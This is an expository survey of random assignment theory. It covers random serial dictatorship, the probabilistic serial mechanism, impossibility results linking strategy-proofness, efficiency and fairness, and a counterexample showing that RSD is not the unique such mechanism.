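Suppose first that agent 1 has some chance of b but prefers a, and agent 2 has some chance of a but prefers b, so they want to trade chances. Suppose also that a lottery over efficient assignments produces these chances.

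- In some assignment, agent 1 gets b. Agent 2 cannot have a there, because the two would trade, so agent 3 has a and agent 2 has c. Agent 3 must prefer a to b, since otherwise it would trade with agent 1.
- In some other assignment, agent 2 gets a. Agent 1 cannot have b there, so agent 3 has b and agent 1 has c. Agent 3 must prefer b to a, since otherwise it would trade with agent 2.

Agent 3 cannot have both preferences, so no such pair of agents exists.

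The only other possibility is a cycle through all three agents. Say agent 1 has some chance of b but prefers a, agent 2 has some chance of c but prefers b, and agent 3 has some chance of a but prefers c. Consider an assignment in the lottery that gives b to agent 1. It cannot give c to agent 2 and a to agent 3, because all three would then gain by trading around the cycle. So agent 2 has a and agent 3 has c. Agent 2 must prefer a to b, or it would trade with agent 1. Since agent 2 also prefers b to c, it prefers a to c. But agent 2 has some chance of c, and agent 3 has some chance of a and prefers c, so both would gain by trading chances, which the argument about pairs has already ruled out.

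With four agents, the argument about pairs fails because a single agent no longer has to hold both wanted objects in turn. In the four-agent example where PS beats RSD, agents 1 and 3 would like to trade chances of a and b. Agent 2 has a whenever agent 1 is left with b, and agent 4 has b whenever agent 3 is left with a. Agent 2 prefers a and agent 4 prefers b, so neither would give up its object, and no agent needs contradictory preferences.

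Bogomolnaia and Moulin also proved that, with three agents, only RSD meets the three requirements. Chun and Yun showed that this remains true when upper and lower invariance replace strategy-proofness. They sorted the 216 possible profiles into six types and derived the table for each.

The method used in the impossibility proof can also recover the table for X, Y and Z, whose rankings are abc, bac and acb. It starts with all three agents reporting abc, so every entry is 1/3.

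1. Let Z swap b and c. Its chance of a stays at 1/3. As the only agent that prefers c to b, it has no chance of b and gets c with probability 2/3. X and Y are left with a 1/6 chance of c each.
2. Let Y now swap a and b. Its chance of c stays at 1/6 by lower invariance. It has no chance of a, because it alone prefers b to a, so it gets b with probability 5/6.
3. Take the two swaps in the opposite order to find Z's chances. When Y swaps first, Y gives up all chance of a, and X and Z get a with probability 1/2 each. Z's chance of a stays at 1/2 when Z then swaps b and c, by upper invariance. Z has no chance of b, because it alone prefers c to b, so it gets c with probability 1/2.
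4. X gets what remains, which is 1/2 of a, 1/6 of b and 1/3 of c.

These are the probabilities that RSD produces. In a group of three, the two routes to the same profile always lead to compatible tables.

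## Checking whether different requirements avoid the conflict

Equal treatment of equals applies only to agents who submit identical rankings, which may be rare in practice. A designer might therefore hope that a different fairness requirement would be more compatible with strategy-proofness and efficiency.

### Other fairness requirements

Nesterov (2014), in *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment*, examined three alternatives. One is envy-freeness. The other two are weaker:

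- *Weak envy-freeness*: no agent's lottery is stochastically dominated, according to its own ranking, by a different lottery that another agent holds.
- *Equal-division lower bound*: each agent's lottery stochastically dominates the uniform lottery, which gives a 1/n chance of every object.

Envy-freeness implies both of these and equal treatment, but none of the three weaker requirements implies another. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether the two new requirements avoid the conflict.

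There are practical reasons to want these requirements. An agent with a dominated lottery can show from the rankings and lotteries alone that someone else did better, which Nesterov suggests could support a claim of discrimination. When an organiser ignores preferences, as happens when Japanese teachers are sent to Japanese schools abroad, people get equal division. Switching to a mechanism that satisfies the equal-division lower bound would leave nobody worse off.

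The table gives the position for strategy-proof mechanisms.

| Fairness requirement | With ex-post efficiency | With ordinal efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | Impossible with 3 or more agents | Impossible with 3 or more agents |
| Weak envy-freeness | RSD | Impossible with 4 or more agents |
| Equal-division lower bound | RSD | Impossible with 4 or more agents |
| Equal treatment of equals | RSD | Impossible with 4 or more agents |

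RSD satisfies the equal-division lower bound because an agent has a 1/n chance of each place in the order, and in place k it gets one of its top k objects. Any mechanism that is at least as good as RSD for everyone must also satisfy the bound, so by the theorem, no such mechanism can be both strategy-proof and ordinally efficient when there are four or more agents. The theorem does not rule out strategy-proof mechanisms that improve on RSD without being ordinally efficient.

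A short proof of the impossibility for envy-freeness uses the earlier three-agent profile, in which X ranks the objects a > b > c, Y ranks them b > a > c, and Z ranks them a > c > b. Suppose a mechanism is ex-post efficient and envy-free.

1. Y never gets a. Otherwise X or Z would have b, and would swap with Y.
2. X and Z both rank a first, so envy-freeness gives each of them a with probability 1/2.
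3. Z never gets b. Otherwise Y would have c, and would swap with Z. So Z gets c with probability 1/2.
4. X and Y both rank c last. If one had a higher chance of c, it could envy the other, so each gets c with probability 1/4.

If Y instead reports a, b, c, all three agents rank a first and each gets it with probability 1/3. Z still never gets b, so it gets c with probability 2/3, and X and Y each get c with probability 1/6. Y's chance of c has fallen from 1/4 to 1/6 even though Y only swapped its top two objects, which violates lower invariance. Y gains from the lie if it likes a almost as much as b.

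PS produces exactly these probabilities. RSD gives Y a 1/6 chance of c under both reports, but it lets X envy Y at the first profile.

### How little efficiency envy-freeness allows

A designer who insists on envy-freeness and strategy-proofness has to accept less than ex-post efficiency. In *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment*, Basteck and Ehlers (2021) worked out how much less. They began with *unanimity*, which requires that every agent get its favourite object for certain whenever all the favourites are different. This is a very mild form of efficiency, since it applies only when the agents' interests do not clash. They proved that with three or more agents, no mechanism is unanimous, strategy-proof and envy-free.

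They then found that, in these easy cases with n agents, a mechanism that always hands out every object can guarantee each agent at most a 2/n chance of getting its favourite. With ten people who all want different rooms, the guarantee is at most 1/5, although giving everyone their favourite would harm nobody.

One mechanism reaches this limit. The organiser draws one agent at random, gives it its favourite object, and distributes everything else by a uniform lottery. An agent whose favourite nobody else ranks first gets it with probability

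$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1} = \frac{2}{n}.$$

Truth-telling is optimal because an agent's report matters only if the organiser draws that agent. But RSD stochastically dominates this mechanism, so removing envy this way leaves agents worse off than under RSD. Basteck and Ehlers call this "a rather unsatisfactory solution".

With three agents, withholding objects can raise the guarantee from 2/3 to 17/18, but the best possible guarantee never rises as the number of agents grows.

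### Agents who already own something

The equal-division lower bound treats each agent as owning a 1/n share of every object. More generally, agents may start with *endowments*, such as the rooms they already occupy. A mechanism is *individually rational* if each agent's lottery stochastically dominates its endowment.

Stergios Athanassoglou and Jay Sethuraman proved in 2011 that when endowments can be fractional and there are at least four agents, no mechanism can be strategy-proof, ordinally efficient and individually rational at once. Donthu, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Assignment Rules*, note that the 2011 proof covers four agents who each own a quarter of every object. In that case, individual rationality is the same as Nesterov's lower bound. They also report that Haris Aziz extended the impossibility in 2015 to mechanisms that are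 only weakly strategy-proof.

The three requirements are compatible if each agent owns one whole object. *Top trading cycles*, the trading procedure that Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez compared with RSD, satisfies all three. Donthu and colleagues proved that no other mechanism does, even if it uses lotteries. Their proof needs only a weak incentive condition, that lying cannot raise an agent's chance of getting its true favourite object.

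To see the main idea with two agents, suppose agent 1 owns a and ranks b first, while agent 2 owns b and ranks a first. If each ranks its own object second, individual rationality means each can receive only a or b, and efficiency then requires them to trade with certainty. If agent 1 moves a further down its ranking, it must still get b for certain, because otherwise it could gain by reporting its previous ranking. The same applies to agent 2, and the argument extends to longer cycles.

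Ownership avoids the conflict by giving up equal treatment. Top trading cycles involves no lottery, so two agents with the same ranking can get very different objects. Assigning the endowments at random would restore equal treatment, but the mechanism would then be equivalent to RSD and equally inefficient.

### Keeping lower invariance instead of upper invariance

PS gives up lower invariance and keeps swap monotonicity and upper invariance. Mennle and Seuken investigated whether a similar mechanism could keep lower invariance and give up upper invariance. PS also has three regularity properties:

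- *Anonymity*: exchanging two agents' rankings exchanges their lotteries. This implies equal treatment of equals.
- *Neutrality*: renaming the objects renames them in the outcome and changes nothing else.
- *Non-bossiness*: an agent cannot change anyone else's lottery without changing its own.

Their second theorem states that no mechanism for four or more agents combines these properties with swap monotonicity, lower invariance and ordinal efficiency, so PS has no lower-invariant counterpart.

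The proof starts from the standard four-agent profile, where agents 1 and 2 report abcd and agents 3 and 4 report badc. Exchanging the two pairs of agents and swapping the names of a and b, and of c and d, gives the same profile. So agent 1's chance of b must equal agent 3's chance of a. If these chances were positive, the two agents would both gain by trading them, so ordinal efficiency requires both to be zero. The same reasoning for c and d gives the PS table.

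Now agent 3 moves a to the bottom of its ranking, one swap at a time. By swap monotonicity, each swap either leaves its lottery unchanged or lowers its chance of a. That chance is already zero, so its lottery stays the same, and by non-bossiness everyone else's does too. The same argument applies to agent 4. Mennle and Seuken extend the table to other profiles in this way until they reach a contradiction with lower invariance.

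The theorem does not resolve Chun and Yun's question about lower invariance, ordinal efficiency and equal treatment alone, because it also assumes the other properties. However, the proof with X, Y and Z uses only the lower invariance part of strategy-proofness, so it shows that no mechanism is lower invariant, ordinally efficient and envy-free, even for three agents.

### Other standards of efficiency

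An ordinally efficient random assignment is ex-ante efficient for *some* profile of utility functions that fits the agents' rankings. These may not be the agents' actual utility functions, which a designer who knows only the rankings cannot observe. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (Heo, Manjunath and Alva, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, unambiguous efficiency, which requires a random assignment to be efficient for *every* profile of utility functions that fits the rankings. Equivalently, any other random assignment gives at least one agent a lottery that the agent's current lottery stochastically dominates.

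Unambiguous efficiency conflicts with equal treatment even if nobody lies. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's example of three people who rank three jobs alike, equal treatment forces the uniform table, which gives each person a one-third chance of each job. That table is ordinally efficient but not unambiguously efficient, because all three people gain from a different lottery. The problem is general, because Heo and colleagues proved that under an unambiguously efficient assignment, no two agents can both have a chance at more than two of the same objects.

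This standard leaves little room for randomness. Suppose a serial dictatorship shuffles a block of neighbouring agents and fixes everyone else's place. The result is guaranteed to be ordinally efficient if the block contains at most three agents, but guaranteed to be unambiguously efficient only if it contains at most two. Heo and colleagues also characterised the strategy-proof mechanisms that meet their standard, assuming neutrality, non-bossiness and the condition that if an agent changes only the part of its ranking below some object, nobody's chance of getting that object changes. In each of these mechanisms, agents choose in turn, either singly or in pairs. A single agent takes its favourite remaining object, while a pair tosses a possibly biased coin to decide who chooses first.

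A designer might instead drop the assumption that people maximise expected utility, since experiments show systematic violations of it. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, study agents who use *pairwise comparison*, preferring one lottery to another if, in independent draws from the two, the first is more likely to yield the better object. This rule can compare any two lotteries, including those that stochastic dominance leaves unranked. Efficiency under this rule is therefore harder to achieve than ordinal efficiency, but envy-freeness is easier to achieve than under stochastic dominance.

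PS fails the stricter requirement, rank efficiency, when three agents rank the objects a, b, c, d and the fourth ranks them b, a, c, d.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS: agents 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| PS: agent 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Alternative: agents 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 5/24 |
| Alternative: agent 4 | 0 | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

By pairwise comparison, all four agents prefer the alternative. Agent 4, for example, does better under the alternative with probability 5/16 and under PS with probability 9/32. Becker and colleagues cite simulations in which every agent preferred the same alternative to PS at more than a quarter of the sampled profiles with four agents and at more than 90% with seven.

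They show that a version of Hylland and Zeckhauser's market, with equal budgets and agents who choose by pairwise comparison, is both efficient and envy-free in this sense. At the profile with X, Y and Z, this market gives b to Y for certain and gives X and Z each an equal chance of getting a or c.

This reconciles efficiency with fairness but does not restore strategy-proofness. Efficiency by pairwise comparison implies ordinal efficiency, and envy-freeness by pairwise comparison implies weak envy-freeness. With four or more agents, Nesterov's second impossibility therefore rules out any strategy-proof mechanism that is both efficient and envy-free by pairwise comparison. If agents do choose by pairwise comparison, the designer could require only that truth-telling be optimal under that rule. Becker and colleagues conjecture that even this weaker requirement is incompatible with efficiency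 by pairwise comparison and equal treatment, but the question is open.

### Allowing more kinds of preferences

The basic model assumes that agents never rank two objects equally, but real participants may be indifferent between two identical rooms. Allowing ties makes the conflict worse. Aziz, Luo and Rizkallah (2017), in *Incompatibility of efficiency and strategyproofness in the random assignment setting with indifferences*, studied mechanisms that agree with PS whenever all rankings are strict. When there are three or more agents and ties are allowed, no such mechanism is both ex-post efficient and weakly strategy-proof. This holds even without a fairness requirement on profiles with ties.

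Their proof keeps agent 1's ranking at abc and agent 2's at acb while agent 3 changes its report.

| Agent 3's report | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| bca | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| a and b tied, then c | 0 | at least 5/6 | at most 1/6 |

The first two rows come from PS. In the last row, agent 3 cannot get a, because one of the others would then have b and prefer a, and agent 3 would be willing to swap. If agent 3 is truly indifferent between a and b, reporting abc would give it one of them with probability 5/6. Weak strategy-proofness therefore requires that honestly reporting the tie give it b with probability at least 5/6. But then an agent whose true ranking is bca gains by reporting a tie, because this raises its chance of b from 3/4 to at least 5/6 and still gives it no chance of a, its last choice. The resulting lottery dominates the one it gets by reporting honestly,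 which weak strategy-proofness forbids.

A designer could look for a mechanism that does not extend PS. Katta and Sethuraman proved that when preferences can include ties, no ordinally efficient and envy-free mechanism is weakly strategy-proof. Becker and colleagues conjecture that the same is true if equal treatment replaces envy-freeness.

Letting agents reject objects also makes the conflict worse. Basteck and Ehlers proved that no mechanism can then be both strategy-proof and envy-free and still meet even a requirement much weaker than efficiency: nobody should receive an unacceptable object, or end up with nothing while an object they would accept goes unused.

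### Ruling out some preferences

A designer who knows something about the agents' preferences can exclude some rankings in advance, but this does not always remove the conflict. It remains when preferences are single-peaked, and also when all agents rank all objects but one in the same order, a case that Hee-In Chang and Youngsub Chun studied in 2017. Chun and Yun's impossibility proof also covers this case, because its four rankings (abcd, bacd, bcad and bcda) differ only in the position of a.

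Some kinds of agreement among agents' preferences remove the conflict. Preferences have a *tier structure* if all agents rank certain groups of objects in the same order and disagree only within the groups. Flats might be grouped by size, for example. Basteck and Ehlers report that in 2019 Peng Liu and Huaxia Zeng identified a class of restricted tier structures under which strategy-proofness, ordinal efficiency and equal treatment are compatible.

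The reason is easy to see when each group contains at most two objects and the designer uses PS. All n agents eat from the best group first and finish a pair of objects at time 2/n, whatever they report. An agent's report about one group therefore cannot affect its chances in another. Within a pair, the agent's total share is fixed at 2/n, and starting on the less preferred object never gives the agent more of the preferred one.

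The conflict also disappears when all agents rank the objects alike and differ only in which objects they would accept. For example, everyone might prefer earlier appointment slots, but each person has a private deadline. *A simple random assignment problem with a unique solution* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2002) proves that in this setting PS is the only mechanism that is strategy-proof and ordinally efficient and treats equals equally.

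PS is strategy-proof here because an agent can lie only about its deadline. Reporting a later deadline leaves its chances of the acceptable slots unchanged and adds a chance of slots it cannot use. Reporting an earlier one leaves its chances of the slots before that date unchanged but gives up its chance of the remaining acceptable slots. An agent cannot pretend to prefer a later slot to get a share of it before it runs out, which is the kind of lie that benefits agents under PS in the general model.

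PS also improves on RSD in this setting. Suppose the slots are a, b and c, from earliest to latest. Agent 1 can use only a, agent 2 can use a or b, and agents 3 and 4 can use any of the three.

- Under PS, all four agents eat a until time 1/4. Agents 2, 3 and 4 then eat b until time 7/12, and agents 3 and 4 eat c until time 1. Agents 3 and 4 each get a slot for certain.
- Under RSD, agent 1 takes a with probability 1/4, and agent 2 then takes b with probability 1/3. When both happen, agents 3 and 4 are left competing for c, so each of them goes without a slot with probability 1/24.

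All other probabilities are the same under the two mechanisms, so PS is better for agents 3 and 4 and no worse for agents 1 and 2.

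## Keeping full strategy-proofness: random serial dictatorship and what it costs

Unless agents' preferences have a special structure, a designer who insists on strategy-proofness and equal treatment has to give up ordinal efficiency. The usual choice is then RSD. For most market sizes, other mechanisms also satisfy strategy-proofness, equal treatment and ex-post efficiency, although economists suspected for two decades that RSD was the only one. Even so, RSD has turned out to be hard to improve on.

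### When RSD is inefficient

RSD's inefficiency extends beyond the standard four-agent profile. Aziz (2016), in *A Comment on the Averseness of Random Serial Dictatorship to Stochastic Dominance*, showed that RSD fails ordinal efficiency at every profile where at least one ex-post efficient random assignment fails it.

If any mixture of efficient assignments is dominated, RSD is dominated too, because it gives every efficient assignment positive probability. In an efficient assignment, at least one agent gets its favourite object, since otherwise some agents could trade in a cycle or take an unused object. Put that agent first, remove it and its object, and repeat the argument with the rest. Serial dictatorship in the resulting order produces the assignment, so RSD produces it with probability at least 1/n!. RSD's lottery therefore contains a small share of the dominated mixture, and replacing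 that share with the better lottery improves on RSD.

Agents could recover the loss by lying together. In the standard profile, suppose agents 1 and 2 report a, c, b, d instead of a, b, c, d, while agents 3 and 4 report b, d, a, c instead of b, a, d, c. The first pair then competes only for a and c and the second pair only for b and d, so RSD produces the PS table and all four agents gain. But no agent has a reason to keep to the agreement. If a is gone and b is still available when agent 1's turn comes, a truthful report would get it b, which it prefers to c.

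RSD protects against lies by individuals but not by groups. Sophie Bade proved in 2016 that no ex-post efficient mechanism that treats agents symmetrically protects against group lies.

### The conjecture that RSD is unique

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's result for three agents suggested that RSD might be the only strategy-proof and ex-post efficient mechanism with equal treatment of equals for any number of agents. If so, a designer who wanted all three properties would have had to use RSD.

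The question is hard because a mechanism for n agents and n objects has to specify n² probabilities at each of (n!)ⁿ profiles. That is about 5.3 million probabilities with four agents and 622 billion with five. *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* (2023) treated these probabilities as unknowns. After weakening strategy-proofness and ex-post efficiency, it reduced the conjecture for a given n to whether a matrix has full rank, meaning that a system of linear equations determines every unknown. Fedor Sandomirskiy and others confirmed the four-agent case by computer.

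Aytek Erdil found in 2014 that the conjecture fails if agents can refuse objects. Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, refuted it for agents who accept every object. Their construction works for at least five agents and at least five objects.

### How the counterexample works

Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, adapted the construction to four agents and five objects, which makes it easier to follow. Take this profile:

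| Agent | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | e, a, c, then the rest |
| 3 | e, b, c, then the rest |
| 4 | e, d, c, then the rest |

Under RSD, agent 1 gets a with probability 3/4, b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 1/12. It gets c only in the orders 4, 2, 3, 1 and 4, 3, 2, 1, where the others take e, a and b first. In other orders, such as 3, 1, 2, 4, nobody takes b. Some probability of b therefore goes unused, although agent 1 prefers b to c.

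The new mechanism moves a small probability ε, less than 1/24, from two of the orders to two others.

| Order | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | c | a | b | e | −ε |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | a | c | e | d | −ε |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 | b | a | e | d | +ε |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | a | c | b | e | +ε |

Agents 2, 3 and 4 keep the same chances, while agent 1 trades probability ε of getting c for probability ε of getting b. All four assignments come from serial dictatorships, so the mechanism remains ex-post efficient.

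The probabilities of the orders now depend on the reports, which could have violated strategy-proofness. The mechanism is still strategy-proof for agents 2, 3 and 4 because each gets the same lottery as under RSD at every profile.

Agent 1 receives the adjustment whenever it ranks a and b above c and d and the others report as in the table. The mechanism adds ε to its chance of whichever of a and b it ranks lower, and takes ε from its chance of whichever of c and d it ranks higher. This creates two temptations to lie:

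- By reporting b above a, agent 1 would receive the extra ε as a chance of a. But this report would cut its ordinary chance of a from 3/4 to 1/6.
- By reporting d above c, it would lose ε of d instead of ε of c. But it would then get d in the orders where it could have had c.

RSD already punishes both lies by more than ε, so honesty remains optimal. The construction exploits this slack.

Finally, we average the mechanism over all 24 ways of giving the four roles to the four agents, which makes it independent of their names. The result has all three properties and dominates RSD, which disproves the conjecture. But the improvement is tiny, since agent 1 gains less than 1/576 of b at this profile and nobody gains anything at most other profiles, so designers have little practical reason to abandon RSD.

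### Where another mechanism beats RSD

Ben Zaquen and Holzman worked out exactly when the old conjecture holds. They also found market sizes at which a mechanism with the same three properties dominates RSD. In the table, n is the number of agents and m the number of objects, with at least two of each.

| Market size | Is RSD the only mechanism with the three properties? | Does another such mechanism dominate it? |
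|---|---|---|
| n ≤ 3 | Yes | No |
| n = m = 4 | Yes | No |
| 4 ≤ n < m | No | Yes |
| n = m ≥ 5 | No | Open |
| n = m + 1 ≥ 4 | No | Open |
| n ≥ m + 2 | No | Yes |

In the basic model with equal numbers of agents and objects, nobody yet knows whether a mechanism with these properties can dominate RSD.

With many more agents than objects, the gain need not be tiny. Suppose four agents compete for a and b, and two prefer each object. RSD gives each agent its favourite with probability 5/12, the other object with probability 1/12, and nothing with probability 1/2. PS is better for everyone, because it gives each agent its favourite with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. PS is also strategy-proof when there are only two objects, for the same reason that it is strategy-proof within a pair of objects in a tier structure.

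### Bounded invariance

Basteck and Ehlers did find a sense in which RSD cannot be improved on. A mechanism satisfies *bounded invariance* if, whenever an agent changes its ranking only below some object, everyone's chance of getting that object stays the same. Heo and colleagues used the same condition in studying unambiguous efficiency.

RSD has this property because an agent's ranking below an object matters only once that object has been taken. The counterexample lacks the property. Agent 3 ranks e, b and c at the top. If it moves c further down, the profile no longer qualifies for the adjustment, and agent 1 loses its extra chance of b even though agent 3 has not changed its ranking from b upwards.

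Basteck and Ehlers proved that when each agent receives an object, no strategy-proof and boundedly invariant mechanism dominates RSD or any other mechanism that is ex-post efficient, strategy-proof and boundedly invariant. To improve on RSD for everyone while keeping strategy-proofness, a designer therefore has to let an agent's ranking of less preferred objects affect other people's chances of getting the objects that agent ranks higher.

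The theorem does not extend to markets where some agents must receive no object. In the example with four agents and two objects, PS is strategy-proof and dominates RSD. It also satisfies bounded invariance trivially, because an agent ranking only two objects has just one below its favourite and so nothing to reorder.

Requiring bounded invariance does not make RSD unique either. Ben Zaquen and Holzman constructed other mechanisms that also satisfy bounded invariance, anonymity and neutrality, for markets with at least six objects and at most one more object than agents. In large enough markets, alternatives to RSD remain even when non-bossiness is required as well.

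### Properties that single out RSD

Theorists have had to strengthen strategy-proofness to single out RSD. Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, use *obvious strategy-proofness*, which Shengwu Li introduced in 2017. It applies to procedures in which people choose one after another. Whenever someone has to choose, the worst result that can follow from playing honestly must be at least as good as the best result that can follow from departing from honest play.

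RSD is obviously strategy-proof if people come forward in a random order and pick from what is left. Each person can get their favourite remaining object by picking it, and any other choice gives them something worse. Pycia and Troyan proved that RSD is the only efficient and symmetric mechanism that can be run in an obviously strategy-proof way.

The result depends on how the organiser runs RSD. If people submit full rankings in advance, as families do in Amsterdam's secondary school assignment, honesty is still optimal but no longer obviously so. An honest person may come last in the order and get a bad object, while the same person could list their second choice first, come early in the order and get it. The worst outcome of honesty is worse than the best outcome of lying, so people have to compare the two reports under each possible order to see that lying never helps.

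Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, strengthens strategy-proofness in a different way, with a condition called *probabilistic monotonicity*. The probability of a deterministic assignment must not fall when agents' rankings change, as long as no object moves from below an agent's assigned object to above it in that agent's ranking. Basteck proved that RSD is the only ex-post efficient mechanism that satisfies this condition and equal treatment of equals.

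The counterexample violates the condition, as one of its assignments shows. When the agents choose in the order 3, 1, 2, 4, agents 1 to 4 receive a, c, e and d respectively. If agent 1 swaps b and c in its ranking, the adjustment disappears and this assignment becomes more likely by ε. Swapping them back makes the assignment less likely, even though it gives agent 1 its favourite object, a, under both rankings.

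Probabilistic monotonicity applies to the lottery over whole assignments, whereas strategy-proofness concerns only each agent's own chances. A designer has to decide whether to impose this extra requirement. It has some appeal as a way of making outcomes respond to preferences, but participants can be confident without it that reporting truthfully is their best strategy.

Basteck's theorem also explains why many other procedures are equivalent to RSD. Bade proved in 2020 that any deterministic mechanism that is efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy becomes RSD when agents are assigned to its roles uniformly at random. The equivalence between RSD and trading from random endowments is a special case. A designer therefore gains nothing by choosing a more elaborate mechanism of this kind and then randomizing the roles.

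### Waste when agents can refuse objects

In many applications, people can refuse what they are offered. For example, a family may prefer a private school to some public ones. The organiser then risks leaving objects unused while people who want them go without.

Giorgio Martini proved in 2016 that every strategy-proof mechanism satisfying equal treatment of equals is wasteful at some preference profile. This means that an object goes unused with positive probability even though some agent prefers it to something they may receive, which may be nothing. The theorem doesn't assume any other form of efficiency.

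In their 2026 paper on minimal waste, Basteck and Ehlers measured how large the waste must be. They call a mechanism *q-agent-object-wasteful* if, at some profile, an agent gets nothing with probability at least q, and an object the agent would accept goes unused with probability at least q. The organiser could then raise the agent's chance of getting the object by q without changing any other probability.

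Their example has four agents and three objects. Agent 1 accepts a and then c, agent 2 accepts b and then c, and agents 3 and 4 accept b and then a. RSD gives these results over the 24 equally likely orders:

- **Object c goes unused in four orders**: 1, 2, 3, 4; 1, 2, 4, 3; 2, 1, 3, 4; and 2, 1, 4, 3. Agents 1 and 2 come first and take a and b. Agents 3 and 4 would not accept c.
- **Agent 1 gets nothing in four orders**: 3, 4, 2, 1; 4, 3, 2, 1; 3, 2, 4, 1; and 4, 2, 3, 1. Agents 3 and 4 take b and a, and agent 2 takes c because b is gone at its turn.

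Both events have probability 4/24 = 1/6. Counting the other outcomes in the same way gives the full table.

| RSD | a | b | c | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 14/24 | 0 | 6/24 | 4/24 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 8/24 | 14/24 | 2/24 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 5/24 | 8/24 | 0 | 11/24 |
| Unused | 0 | 0 | 4/24 | |

Agent 1 never gets nothing while c is still available, whatever the order, so no waste is visible after the draw. The waste appears only in the probabilities, like the trades that RSD leaves undone in the standard example. The organiser could remove it by making the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 2, 1 less likely and the orders 3, 1, 2, 4 and 2, 4, 1, 3 more likely. Agent 1 would then get c more often and nothing less often, and everyone else would keep the same chances. But again, the organiser would have to choose the orders based on the reports.

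### The smallest possible waste

Basteck and Ehlers proved that with at least four agents and at least three objects, agent-object waste must reach at least 1/6 at some profile for every mechanism in either of two classes:

- strategy-proof and ex-post efficient mechanisms with equal treatment of equals;
- strategy-proof mechanisms that never leave an agent with nothing while an object it would accept is unused, never assign an unacceptable object, and satisfy *equal treatment of almost equals*.

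Equal treatment of almost equals applies to two agents who rank the objects identically and whose lists of acceptable objects differ by at most one. It requires that both agents have the same chance of getting each object that both accept. This condition is slightly stronger than equal treatment of equals, but the second class requires less efficiency.

The proof uses the example's profile, except that agent 2 also accepts a as its third choice. The required properties force agent 1's chance of a and agent 2's chance of c to be 14/24 each, as under RSD. That leaves 10/24 of c for agent 1, whose remaining probability is also 10/24, so the waste is 10/24 minus agent 1's chance of c. Basteck and Ehlers then change the reports one agent at a time, much as in the eight-profile proof, and show by contradiction that agent 1's chance of c is at most 6/24.

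With exactly four agents or exactly three objects, RSD never wastes more than 1/6 in this sense, which is the minimum for these sizes. With fewer than four agents or fewer than three objects, it has no agent-object waste. Other mechanisms in both classes satisfy the same properties but waste 5/24.

A second measure, *object waste*, adds up the probabilities of getting nothing for all agents who would accept an unused object. Suppose agent 1 accepts a and then b, agent 2 accepts c and then b, agent 3 accepts only a, and agent 4 accepts only c. Under RSD, b goes unused whenever agent 1 comes before agent 3 and agent 2 comes before agent 4, which has probability 1/4. Agents 1 and 2 each get nothing with probability 1/8, so their probabilities also add up to 1/4. For the same two classes, object waste is at least 1/4 at some profile, and RSD attains this bound when there are three objects and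 at least four agents.

Erdil (2014) proved that when agents can refuse objects, some strategy-proof mechanism dominates RSD. But at the sizes where RSD attains the bounds, no such mechanism can reduce the worst-case waste while keeping ex-post efficiency and equal treatment of equals.

It remains open whether a strategy-proof mechanism that guarantees only equal treatment of equals could eliminate agent-object waste. Martini's theorem does not settle this, because its definition of waste includes cases where an agent receives a less preferred object as well as cases where an agent receives nothing.

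### Random deferred acceptance

School districts often use *deferred acceptance*, in which each object has its own priority order over the agents. Each agent applies to its favourite object, and each object provisionally goes to the applicant with the highest priority. Rejected agents apply to their next choice and may displace its provisional holder. The process ends when nobody is rejected. *Random deferred acceptance* draws a separate uniformly random order for each object. If all objects share a single random order, the mechanism is RSD.

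Basteck and Ehlers found that with four agents and three objects, random deferred acceptance always keeps agent-object waste below 1/6. At the profile in the example, object c goes unused with probability 1/9, compared with 1/6 under RSD. Agents 3 and 4 do better than under RSD, but agent 2 does worse, and its chance of getting nothing rises from 1/12 to 1/6. The second measure, object waste, does not improve, because it still reaches at least 1/4 at some profile.

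Random deferred acceptance is strategy-proof and treats equals equally, but it is not ex-post efficient and does not treat almost equals equally. An example with three agents shows both failures. Agents 1 and 3 accept only a and b, agent 1 preferring a and agent 3 preferring b, while agent 2 accepts only a. If agent 2 beats agent 1 for a, agent 1 applies for b and may displace agent 3, who then applies for a and may displace agent 2.

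When this happens, agent 1 holds b and agent 3 holds a, but each prefers the other's object. Agent 2 can also lose a through this chain, so its chance of a is only 5/12, while agent 1's is 1/2, although the two agents differ only in whether they would accept b. A designer who chooses this mechanism to reduce waste therefore has to explain why some agents want to trade afterwards.

Random deferred acceptance is also dominated by another strategy-proof mechanism. With four agents and three objects, all three priority orders coincide with probability 1/576, and random deferred acceptance then works exactly like RSD. Using Erdil's improvement in place of RSD in that case gives the dominating mechanism.

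### Large markets

Two theorems about RSD's efficiency in large markets make different assumptions about how the market grows and reach seemingly opposite conclusions. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms* (Che and Kojima, 2010) keeps the number of object types fixed and lets the number of copies of each type grow. It proves that the assignment probabilities under RSD and PS converge, so RSD's inefficiency disappears in the limit. *Asymptotic Ordinal Inefficiency of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Manea, 2009) lets the number of object types grow instead, and proves that the fraction of preference profiles at which RSD is ordinally efficient falls to zero.

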